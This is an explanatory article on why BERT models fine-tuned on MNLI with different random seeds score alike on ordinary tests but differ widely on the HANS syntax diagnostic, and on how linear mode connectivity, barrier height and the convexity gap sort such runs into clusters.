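# Why fine-tuned BERT models that differ only in random seed generalize differently, and how linear connectivity groups them

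## Fine-tuning, random seeds and tests of syntax

Fine-tuning takes a neural network already trained on a large body of general text and trains it further on a smaller set of labelled examples for a particular task. A number called the random seed fixes the random choices made in this process, and each complete fine-tuning with its own seed is called a run. Copies of the same language model, fine-tuned on the same examples with different seeds, can score within about a percentage point of each other on the ordinary test and still give very different answers to questions that depend on sentence structure. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) connects these differences to the geometry of the trained networks. The researchers averaged the weights of pairs of runs and found that the runs fall into groups that roughly match different ways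 of solving the task.

### BERT and the two things a seed changes

These experiments use BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). BERT turns each piece of a text into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, in which every word can draw on the words before and after it. The base version has 12 layers and about 110 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Its pretraining used 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia, without human labels. The model had to recover hidden or altered words, which made up 15% of the text at a time, and judge whether one passage followed another in the original text.

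When BERT is fine-tuned on a task about pairs of sentences, it receives the two sentences as one sequence with a special marker at the front. After the last layer, the 768 numbers at that marker represent the whole pair. A new layer, the classifier head, multiplies them by its weights to give one score per label and converts the scores into probabilities. With three labels, the head has 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, plus perhaps a few constants. These start as small random numbers because pretraining gives no values for them. Training then adjusts all the weights, both pretrained and new, in small steps. With the default settings that Juneja and colleagues describe (32 examples per step, three passes through the data), a run on the main dataset below takes about 36,800 steps.

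The seed sets the starting weights of the head and the order of the training examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, varied only these two things across 100 runs and kept the pretrained weights identical. Dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the network's units at each training step, is another source of randomness in BERT's fine-tuning. Descriptions of the seed experiments do not treat it separately, so some of the variation attributed to the head and the order could come from dropout.

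In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the larger version of BERT with separate seeds for the head and the data order. They trained every combination of seeds, 625 runs on each of three small datasets and 225 on a larger one. On a paraphrase dataset, fixing either seed barely reduced the spread in scores. The standard deviation was 0.061 across all runs, and averaged 0.058 among runs that shared a starting head and 0.059 among runs that shared a data order. The head for a two-label task holds only 2,048 of the model's roughly 340 million weights, or 0.0006%, but its starting values may still matter. One starting head ranked first on two of the four tasks, second on another and third on the last, which suggests that some random heads are better starting points than others.

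These figures describe ordinary test scores. Part of the spread comes from runs on the small datasets that failed to learn and did little better than always predicting the most common label. On the one large dataset, with 67,000 training examples, the standard deviation was only 0.0028. Dodge and colleagues did not test how the runs handle unfamiliar sentences, so their results don't show whether the classification head's initial weights or the order of the training examples matters more for syntax.

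### Natural language inference and its shortcuts

Most of the evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, meaning that anyone who accepts the premise must accept the hypothesis. Juneja and colleagues give the premise "The dog scared the cat", which entails the hypothesis "The cat was scared by the dog". The premise does not entail "The dog was scared by the cat", although this hypothesis contains the same words as the first. Judging both hypotheses correctly requires knowing who did what to whom.

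The training data come from MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Paid crowdworkers each read a premise from an existing text, such as a government report or a telephone conversation, and wrote three hypotheses: one that had to be true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that had to be false (contradiction). The training set has 392,702 pairs from five genres. The usual test is in-distribution, meaning that it uses new pairs written in the same way and drawn from the same five genres. Devlin and colleagues report 84.6% accuracy for the base version of BERT on such pairs. Always choosing the most common label would be right a little over a third of the time.

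A model can get much of that score without understanding the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled 53.9% of MNLI's in-distribution test pairs, compared with 35.4% for always guessing the most common label. Crowdworkers who have to write a false sentence often use a negation, so words like "never" and "nothing" become a sign of contradiction. For example, MNLI pairs "You outwitted me" with "You have never outwitted me".

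Another shortcut is to compare the two sentences and answer "entailment" when the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. A worker who needs a true hypothesis can write one by trimming or rearranging the premise, which adds few new words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the MNLI training pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. The label was entailment in 2,158 of them and something else in 261, so the shortcut would be right on 89% of these pairs. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise has a negation that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a model could handle those with a second shortcut about negation. That leaves only 128 pairs, in a training set of almost 393,000, that clearly contradict the word-overlap shortcut. The in-distribution test pairs were made the same way, so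 a model that relies on shared words loses very little accuracy on them.

### HANS: a test that shortcuts fail

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen wrote HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to find out whether models rely on such rules. HANS is a diagnostic set, meaning an out-of-distribution test (one built differently from the training data) in which a particular shortcut gives wrong answers. It targets three shortcuts, or heuristics.

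| Heuristic | What it assumes | A pair where it is right | A pair where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise entails any hypothesis made only of its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor |
| Subsequence | The premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced |
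| Constituent | The premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted → The judges shouted | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept |

The heuristics are nested, because every complete clause of a sentence is also an unbroken stretch of its words, and every such stretch contains only words from the sentence. McCoy and colleagues still kept the test cases separate, so the hypothesis in a lexical overlap example is never a stretch or a clause of its premise. For each heuristic they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 examples from each template, or 10,000 per heuristic. They chose nouns that are plausible as either the subject or the object of the verbs, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis merely because it is absurd. HANS has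 two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and an answer of neutral or contradiction counts as non-entailment.

Half the examples for each heuristic have the answer "entailment" and half do not, and the two halves need separate scores. A model that guesses at random gets about 50% on both. A model that follows the heuristic gets close to 100% on the examples that fit it and close to 0% on the examples that break it. Accuracy far below 50% on the examples that break the heuristic therefore shows that something is pushing the model systematically toward the wrong answer, since a confused model would score near chance. All four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI, including BERT, showed this pattern, scoring under 10% in most of the cases where the heuristics fail. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors",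 their BERT model got none right.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain the models' errors on HANS. McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of the examples to 95 crowdworkers, who scored 76% on average, well below what such workers score on MNLI. But the workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was entailment (75%) or non-entailment (77%), whereas the models' errors were nearly all on examples with the same correct answer.

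The design of the networks does not seem to be the main obstacle either. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, about 8% of MNLI's size, BERT did very well on HANS and no worse on MNLI. It had the capacity to use word order here, but MNLI alone had too few examples that rewarded doing so. A low HANS score shows that a network answers as though it followed a rule about shared words, but it does not prove that the network contains such a rule, since HANS measures only behaviour.

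HANS-LO accuracy is the most important measure for comparing seeds. It is the accuracy on the 5,000 lexical overlap examples where the heuristic gives the wrong answer, so a higher score means less reliance on the shortcut. It ranged from 5% to 55% across the 100 runs of McCoy, Min and Linzen. Overall HANS accuracy shows much less of this variation because it averages the examples that a shortcut gets right with those it gets wrong. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT models with ordinary training and three different seeds averaged 52.4% on HANS as a whole, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, which looks like consistent guessing. On the lexical overlap examples where the heuristic fails, the same models averaged 9.5%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Researchers also use HANS to test larger models. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) interprets low HANS scores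 as a sign that Llama-2-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, uses the same shortcuts after fine-tuning on MNLI.

Quora Question Pairs (QQP) provides a second task, outside inference. It contains about 400,000 pairs of questions labeled for whether they mean the same thing. Few pairs have identical words, and 80% of those that do are labeled as having the same meaning. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built the diagnostic set PAWS-QQP in *PAWS* by swapping words to make pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on PAWS-QQP, about what a model would score by answering "same meaning" every time.

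### The loss as a surface

Ordinary test scores cannot separate runs that differ this much on HANS, so the comparison has to look at something else, and Juneja and colleagues looked at the weights. Training works by lowering a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the correct labels. For a set of n examples, with w standing for all the weights together,

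L(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w),

where xᵢ is the i-th pair of sentences, yᵢ its correct label and p the probability that the model gives to that label. The loss is near zero when the model gives every correct label a probability close to 1, and it grows steeply when the model is confident and wrong. Once the data are fixed, L depends only on w.

If a model had only two weights, one could draw L as a landscape, with the weights as map coordinates and the loss as height. BERT's landscape has about 110 million dimensions, but the same terms apply. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes the loss landscape as a high-dimensional surface with hills and valleys. Every fine-tuning run begins at nearly the same point, since only the tiny head differs, and then moves mostly downhill. Each batch of examples gives a slightly different estimate of which way is down, so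 the order of the examples can change the path.

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT*, plotted two-dimensional slices of the loss surface for BERT-large on four tasks, including MNLI. One axis ran from the pretrained weights to the fine-tuned ones, and the other ran toward a model fine-tuned on a different task. Fine-tuning followed a fairly smooth path down to a wide region of low loss, while training the same network from random weights followed a rougher path to a narrower region. On a small paraphrase dataset, the model stayed close to where it was after five epochs, even when trained for twenty more. A two-dimensional slice cannot show whether there are other low-loss regions elsewhere, and the researchers kept the classifier head fixed at its final values when plotting.

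Informally, a basin is a low region of the loss surface that a run would have to climb to leave. A later section gives the formal definition, which makes it possible to test whether two models share a basin. The loss depends on the data, so MNLI and HANS have different surfaces over the same weights. Two points can have equally low loss on MNLI while one has much higher loss than the other on HANS. Fine-tuning on MNLI uses only the MNLI loss, so it does not favour the point that does better on HANS.

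McCoy, Min and Linzen conjectured that the variation arises because the loss surface has many equally good minima, and the classifier's initial weights and the order of the examples determine, somewhat arbitrarily, which one a run reaches. They measured the models' behaviour but did not examine the surface. If they are right, runs with different strategies should reach different minima, separated by regions of higher loss. Why do runs with the same pretrained weights, the same training data and nearly the same test scores treat syntax so differently? And when during fine-tuning does a run's strategy become fixed?

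## How 100 BERT runs diverge on tests of syntax

The best evidence that seeds alone can change how BERT treats syntax comes from the 100 MNLI runs of McCoy, Min and Linzen. They report that earlier linguistic studies of BERT had generally used the model without fine-tuning or had relied on a few fine-tuning runs, usually one and at most five. With so few runs, nobody could tell whether a success or failure on a test of syntax came from the model's design or from the random seed. They released their results in 2019 and published them in 2020 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks for language.

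### Agreement on ordinary MNLI pairs

Each run fine-tuned the uncased base version of BERT for three passes through the MNLI training set, using Google's published code. The training data included no HANS examples. The in-distribution test was MNLI's matched development set, which has 9,815 sentence pairs. Accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% across the 100 runs, a difference of about 118 pairs.

On data like the training data, the runs also gave similar answers to individual pairs. On average, two runs chose the same label for 93.1% of them. Each run gets about 16% of the pairs wrong. If two runs made unrelated mistakes, they would both be right on about 71% of the pairs and both wrong on about 3%, so they would agree on 74% at most. Agreement of 93.1% between two equally accurate runs means that at least three quarters of one run's mistakes are on pairs that the other run also gets wrong.

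### Disagreement on HANS

On HANS, the runs behaved alike on most of the test and very differently on one part of it. McCoy and colleagues report these ranges across the 100 runs:

| Heuristic | Accuracy where the heuristic is right | Accuracy where the heuristic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 93–98% (mean 96%) | 5–55% (mean 28%, standard deviation 12) |
| Subsequence | 98–100% (mean 99%) | 1–14% (mean 5%, standard deviation 2) |
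| Constituent | 96–100% (mean 99%) | 3–24% (mean 13%, standard deviation 4) |

HANS-LO accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% across the runs. The best run was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing and far below the 97% that three linguists averaged on a sample of HANS. But the high-scoring runs were not guessing, because every run correctly classified at least 93% of the examples where the lexical overlap heuristic gives the right answer. A general tendency to answer "non-entailment" more often cannot explain much of the variation either, because it would lower accuracy on those examples, and the lowest and highest runs differ by only five points there.

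The HANS-LO examples fall into five kinds of sentence pair, or subcases, of equal size.

| Subcase | Example | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
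| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw → The banker called the tourists | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

Accuracy varies a great deal across runs on four subcases but hardly at all on the passive, because every run fails it and the best got only 4% right. This makes it unlikely that some runs learned to identify who did what to whom, since such a run should handle passives too.

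Results for the other two heuristics are similarly mixed. For the constituent heuristic, accuracy ranged from 14% to 70% on pairs such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran". It stayed between 0% and 3% on pairs such as "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author" and "The athletes saw the author". The seed therefore affects accuracy on particular sentence patterns, most of them in HANS-LO, while the models fail on many others regardless of seed.

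In the original HANS study, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested one BERT model, which got 0% on subject-object swaps and averaged about 16% over the five subcases of HANS-LO. Both figures are within the range of the 100 runs but below their means. A run with another seed got two thirds of the swaps right, so the 0% does not show that BERT fine-tuned on MNLI cannot use the difference between subject and object in these pairs.

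### How much of the spread is sampling noise

Two equally good runs would still get slightly different scores on a test of limited size, because each would be lucky on different examples. Suppose that every run has a 28% chance of answering any HANS-LO example correctly, and that the 5,000 answers are independent of one another. The standard deviation of the score is then

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.28 × 0.72 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0063,

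or about 0.6 percentage points. About 95 of every 100 runs would score between 27% and 29%. The observed standard deviation of 12 points is about 19 times as large. The calculation even overstates the noise a little, since some examples are easier than others, and unequal chances with the same average give a smaller spread.

The small differences on MNLI, by contrast, are mostly noise. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, gives the spread that repeated training would produce if a run's mistakes on different examples were independent. The variance of the score is

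(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ),

where εᵢ is the share of runs that get example i wrong. The agreement figure puts a ceiling on this sum. Two runs differ in whether they get example i right with probability 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), and they give different answers to only 6.9% of MNLI pairs, so εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) averages at most 3.45%. The noise then has a standard deviation of at most √(0.0345/9,815), or 0.19 points. A hundred scores with that much noise would typically span about one point, and the 100 runs span 1.2. Choosing the seed with the best MNLI score would thus gain almost nothing on new MNLI pairs.

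Jordan tested the formula by training a small image classifier 60,000 times. The formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Seeds that did well on one half of the test images did almost no better than average on the other half. Jordan also fine-tuned the base version of BERT 1,000 times on a small paraphrase dataset. The test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but after removing the noise, the estimate for real differences in accuracy between runs was 0.21.

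Real differences between seeds grew when the test data differed from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers on photographs and estimated a real standard deviation of 0.034 points on test photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. Jordan says the cause is unknown. The effect is far smaller than the one on HANS-LO but is in the same direction, even though the networks were of a different kind and the test was not built to expose a shortcut.

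### Correlated examples in diagnostic sets

The estimate of 0.6 points treats the 5,000 HANS-LO examples as independent. But they come from a few templates, so a run that misjudges one subject-object swap is likely to misjudge many others.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, measured how much this matters. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run answers example i correctly and 0 otherwise. The variance of accuracy over N examples splits into two parts:

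Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ), with the second sum over all pairs i < j.

The variance in accuracy between runs has an independent part, which comes from each answer varying on its own, and a covariance part, which comes from answers changing together. Zhou and colleagues estimated both parts for several tests by fine-tuning the base version of BERT with ten seeds on MNLI combined with SNLI, an older inference dataset. The table gives the square root of each part in percentage points, so the squares of the two figures add up to the total variance.

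| Test | Total | Independent part | Covariance part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, in-distribution | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| HANS, all examples | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Reasoning about quantities, real-world text | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Reasoning about quantities, synthetic text | 3.47 | 0.31 | 3.45 |

On HANS, almost all the variance comes from examples whose answers change together. The total spread is 1.51 points across all of HANS, compared with 12 points on HANS-LO, which makes up a sixth of it. The two results are roughly consistent, since a 12-point change in HANS-LO accuracy moves the overall score by 2 points. When Zhou and colleagues arranged the HANS examples by template and plotted the correlations between answers, the strong correlations formed blocks that matched the templates. The two tests of quantities also suggest that templates contribute to the effect, since the test made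 from real-world text has much less covariance than the synthetic one. This comparison is loose because the tests also differ in size and content.

With correlated answers, 5,000 examples carry much less information than 5,000 independent ones. The number of independent examples that would give the observed spread is

p(1 − p)/σ² = 0.28 × 0.72 / 0.12² = 14.

The HANS-LO scores vary as much as they would if each run answered only 14 independent questions. Even a weak average correlation of 0.07 between pairs of examples would be enough to produce this variation if every example had the same 28% chance of being answered correctly.

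Given this objection, a run that scores 50% on HANS-LO has not shown 2,500 separate times that it can use syntax, and its score is weak evidence of how it handles sentence patterns outside the templates. But the objection doesn't show that the runs differ only because of which examples HANS contains. The runs would probably rank in much the same order on another 5,000 examples from the same templates. High covariance is also expected if runs follow different rules, since a run that follows the lexical overlap heuristic gets all these examples wrong. Zhou and colleagues take high covariance as a sign that a model may be exploiting a pattern common to many examples.

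The published figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly scores on the five HANS-LO subcases correlate across runs. HANS-LO accuracy is the average of the five scores. Its standard deviation would be about 6 points if the scores were uncorrelated and 13 if they were perfectly correlated. The observed standard deviation of 12 implies an average correlation of roughly 0.8, so runs that do well on subject-object swaps tend to do well on relative clauses and conjunctions too. This favours the view that each run has one general way of treating sentences with shared words, rather than a separate habit for each subcase.

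The passive is the exception, and another result suggests that BERT can treat it separately. In one version of their experiment with HANS-like training examples, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen included passives labeled "non-entailment" but none labeled "entailment". BERT then scored 0% on passives where the hypothesis did follow, possibly because it had learned that a passive premise never entails its hypothesis. It is therefore reasonable to say that the runs differ in "strategy", if that means a tendency across several sentence patterns and not a general command of syntax.

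Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the instability comes from stopping each run at an arbitrary moment. They saved copies of each run during training, used 80% of HANS to choose the best copy, and tested that copy on the remaining 20%. Choosing copies this way instead of by MNLI score raised average accuracy from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the seeds still varied almost as much, with the standard deviation falling only from 1.57 to 1.51 points.

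### Earlier results on artificial tasks

Researchers had already seen such differences between seeds on artificial tasks. Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (*The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, 2018) trained 50 networks to rewrite strings of symbols. All of them scored above 99% on the standard test, but their scores on longer strings ranged from 0.15% to 97.6%. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (*Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, 2018) trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both a rule about word order and a rule about sentence structure. They trained 100 networks of each of six designs on each of two small artificial versions of English. In one design, most networks followed the word-order rule, but one followed the structural rule almost perfectly.

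Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, trained 50,000 networks to combine simple lookup tables, and only about 2% got more than 80% of the unseen combinations right. Retraining 1,000 times from the starting weights of a successful network and 1,000 times from those of an unsuccessful one gave about the same success rate, so the order of training examples seemed to matter more than the starting weights.

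In these studies, the researchers deliberately left certain kinds of examples out of the training data. MNLI pairs ordinary text with sentences written by crowdworkers, and nobody designed it to be ambiguous. The BERT runs also started with identical weights except in the classification head, so differences in initialization could have less effect.

### The conjecture of many local minima

McCoy, Min and Linzen conjecture that the runs settle in different local minima of the loss surface, points where every small change to the weights raises the loss. This requires many minima to be about equally attractive. Few MNLI pairs contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, so a model that follows it can reach nearly the same training loss as one that uses word order. Neural networks like BERT also have weak inductive biases, meaning that their design does little to favour one kind of solution over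 another. The seed can therefore determine which minimum a run reaches.

McCoy and colleagues contrasted this variation with how people learn language. Children hear very different sentences and still arrive at similar grammars, which suggests that human learners have stronger biases than BERT. The researchers therefore proposed making runs more alike by building models with stronger inductive biases, or by using training data that covers more kinds of sentence so that fewer minima fail to account for some of them. They also guessed that runs would vary even more if each started from a separately pretrained BERT.

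The conjecture fits the results, but the experiment did not test it, because McCoy and colleagues recorded only the finished models' answers. The same scores could arise if the runs stopped at different places in a single wide basin, where the MNLI loss is nearly flat but the answers to HANS change gradually. No barrier would then separate a run that scores 5% on HANS-LO from one that scores 55%.

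The scores alone are not enough to tell whether the runs ended in separate minima or a single valley. If the runs fell into two equal, tight groups at the ends of the range, the standard deviation would be about 25 points, but it is 12. Many runs must therefore lie between the extremes, though they could still form either two broad groups or one continuous spread. Settling the question requires measuring the MNLI loss at points between the final weights of two runs. Juneja and colleagues later did this and found clusters. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes dividing the 100 runs by connectivity as essentially equivalent to dividing them by HANS-LO accuracy.

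## How to tell whether two models share a basin

Before Juneja and colleagues examined the 100 BERT runs, researchers widely assumed that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network end up in the same basin. The main evidence came from image classifiers. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took a network pretrained on a large collection of labelled photographs and fine-tuned copies of it on chest X-rays, clip art, sketches and other pictures. They then averaged the weights of two finished runs in varying proportions and tested each mixture. Accuracy generally did not drop between the two runs, and some mixtures did slightly better than either. Mixtures of two networks trained from random weights did clearly worse than both networks, even when the two had started from the same random values.

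The fine-tuned runs also ended up closer together than runs trained from random weights. On clip art, the distance between the weights of two runs was 178 with fine-tuning and 822 with training from random weights. The difference was small on chest X-rays (200 against 255). Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that pretrained weights guide training into a single flat basin. They studied only images and noted that transfer from pretraining works differently in text.

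### Linear mode connectivity

The test comes from work on training from scratch. A mode is a trained model with low loss, and two models have linear mode connectivity if the loss stays about as low along the whole straight line between their weights. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used this property to test whether the random order of the training examples affects where training ends. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training the copies with different random choices. Then they measured the error rate at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the two. If the error never rose more than 2 percentage points above the average error of the two copies, they called the network stable.

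Copies made at the start of training passed this test only for the smallest network. For the others, the worst mixtures did no better than random guessing. Copies of a small network passed if they were made after 3% of training, and copies of a larger network trained on over a million photographs passed if they were made after 20%. Later copies have less training left in which to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues also trained the copies of two networks for a full schedule after the split. The results did not change.

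By this reasoning, the BERT runs should be connected, because they share all of pretraining. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) lists a shared early part of training as one of two settings in which researchers commonly see linear connectivity. (In the other, researchers first rearrange one model's weights to match the other's.) But the copies that Frankle and colleagues compared continued the task they had started, while each BERT run switches from predicting hidden words to judging pairs of sentences and gets a new classifier head.

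### Measuring the loss between two runs

Juneja and colleagues compared every two of the 100 MNLI runs, which makes 4,950 pairs. For runs with weights θ_A and θ_B, each mixture has the weights

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1.

The formula applies to each of the 110 million weights separately. If a weight is 0.2 in one run and 0.6 in the other, it is 0.4 in the equal mixture. The mixture is a new BERT model that gets no further training, and it may work well or badly.

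The researchers took α in steps of 0.1, which gives 11 points including the two runs themselves. They measured the loss of every mixture on the same 512 random examples from MNLI's in-distribution validation data. The full comparison took 114 hours of GPU computing. It did not use HANS, so any match between the resulting clusters and HANS scores is not built into the method.

With a sample of only 512 MNLI pairs, one model's accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. But every mixture is evaluated on the same pairs, so an unusually hard sample raises the loss along the whole line, and this effect largely cancels out when comparing points on the line. Repeating the procedure with 256 examples did not change any run's cluster, although it weakened the correlation between a run's position in the clustering and its HANS-LO accuracy.

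Juneja and colleagues first illustrated the result with the five best and the five worst runs on HANS-LO. Two runs from the same group were well connected. On the straight line between the weights of a high-scoring run and a low-scoring run, the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs rose in the middle and accuracy fell. Fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights had therefore led to solutions that are not connected by a straight line of low loss.

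### Barrier height and the convexity gap

To compare thousands of pairs, the researchers needed one number for each line. The usual choice is the barrier height, which they took from Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*:

BH(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [ L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − (αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)) ].

The barrier is the loss of the mixture minus the weighted average of the two models' own losses, which is what the loss would be if it changed evenly from one model to the other. Frankle and colleagues subtracted the plain average instead. The choice makes little difference when both models have nearly the same loss. But if the losses are 0.40 and 0.60 and the loss changes evenly between them, the plain average gives a barrier of 0.10 at the higher end, while the weighted average correctly gives zero.

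Barrier height can miss a hump in the middle of the line between two models. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points on the line are 0.50, 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.50. The barrier height is 0 because no mixture has a higher loss than the two ends. But the line has two dips, and training that moved downhill along it from the left end would stop in the left dip. The loss would have to rise by 0.10 for training to reach the other dip.

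Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the convexity gap as the largest barrier height on any sub-segment of the line:

CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max over γ and β of BH(γθ₁ + (1 − γ)θ₂, βθ₁ + (1 − β)θ₂), with γ and β between 0 and 1.

In the example, the loss on the sub-segment from the second point to the fourth is 0.30 at both ends and 0.40 in the middle, so its barrier height is 0.10. No other sub-segment has a higher barrier, so the convexity gap is 0.10. The gap is never smaller than the barrier height of the whole line, because the whole line counts as a sub-segment. It is zero exactly when the loss along the line is convex, meaning that it never curves downward.

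There is experimental evidence for lines with two dips. When Juneja and colleagues mixed two runs of the same kind, the mixtures had a lower MNLI loss than either run, so the loss can fall at the start of a line. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shape for accuracy in image classifiers. Mixing about 10% of a second network's weights into a wide network raised its test accuracy by 0.18 points on average, and accuracy fell again toward the middle of the line. A step of the same relative size in a random direction brought no gain. These networks started from different random weights, and the researchers matched their neurons before mixing them, so the result does not show how often the shape occurs among BERT runs.

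The convexity gap is more sensitive to sampling noise than barrier height. With 11 points on the line, barrier height involves nine comparisons, one for each point between the ends, while the convexity gap involves 165, one for every choice of three points. The maximum of so many comparisons will pick up small bumps caused by the sample, so a gap slightly above zero means little. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) describes the usual remedy for barrier height, which is to call two models connected when the barrier is below the noise expected in the loss estimate. The same reasoning applies to the gap. An 11-point grid can also miss a narrow peak.

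### What counts as a shared basin

Juneja and colleagues define a basin with a tolerance, ε. A set S of points in weight space is an ε-convex basin if it is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, and if

L(α₁w₁ + … + αₙwₙ) ≤ ε + α₁L(w₁) + … + αₙL(wₙ)

for any points w₁, …, wₙ in S and any proportions α₁, …, αₙ that are not negative and add up to 1. The loss of a mixture may exceed the weighted average of the losses of its ingredients, but only by ε. With ε = 0 this is the ordinary definition of a convex function, a bowl with no bumps. A group of trained models forms an ε-convex basin if the condition holds for the region that contains all their mixtures.

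Neyshabur and colleagues had used a stricter definition of a basin, which required the loss to be nearly constant inside the region and higher just outside it. Two of their fine-tuned photograph classifiers shared a region where the error rate averaged 21.1% and typically differed from that average by less than 0.4 percentage points. Their definition covers only the floor of a basin, while Juneja and colleagues also included the sloping sides because they wanted to know whether models could move downhill to the same low points, even if the models had not reached them.

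The convexity gap fits this definition, as a short proof shows. Take two models w₁ and w₂ in an ε-convex basin S, and choose any sub-segment of the line between them, with ends u and v. Since S is convex, u and v are also in S. Applying the condition to these two points gives

L(αu + (1 − α)v) − (αL(u) + (1 − α)L(v)) ≤ ε

for every α between 0 and 1. The left-hand side is the quantity that barrier height maximizes, so BH(u, v) ≤ ε. This is true of every sub-segment, including the one with the highest barrier, and therefore CG(w₁, w₂) ≤ ε.

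A gap larger than ε proves that two models do not share an ε-convex basin. A small gap does not prove that they do, and a group may not share one even if every pair has a gap of zero. Suppose that mixing three models in proportions a, b and c gives a loss of 0.30 + 2.7abc. Along the line between any two of them, the third proportion is zero, so the loss stays at 0.30 and all three gaps are zero. In the equal mixture, abc is 1/27 and the loss is 0.40, so the three models do not share an ε-convex basin for any ε below 0.10.

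Juneja and colleagues mapped the MNLI loss over the whole plane through three runs, using a technique from *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021). They found a central barrier even when all three runs were of the same kind. It was smallest for three runs that did well on HANS-LO and largest for a mixed group, where it also reached the edges. The 4,950 lines between pairs of runs cover only the edges of a shape with up to 99 dimensions, and few measurements cover mixtures of three or more runs. It is therefore safer to read "basin" in these results as "a group of runs with low barriers between pairs".

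### From pairs to clusters

The gaps between pairs of runs don't by themselves sort the runs into groups, because run A may be well connected to B, and B to C, while the line from A to C has a barrier. Juneja and colleagues used spectral clustering, a standard method for such cases. It treats the runs as points in a network and links two runs more strongly when the gap between them is smaller. It then uses these links to calculate a position for each run, so that runs with many strong links among them land close together. K-means, another clustering method, divides these positions into a chosen number of groups by assigning each run to the nearest group centre.

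With two groups, the researchers could describe each run by a single number, ‖w − c₁‖ − ‖w − c₂‖, where w is the run's calculated position and c₁ and c₂ are the two centres. Its sign gives the run's group, negative for the first and positive for the second, and its size measures how typical the run is of that group. Runs near the boundary have values near zero.

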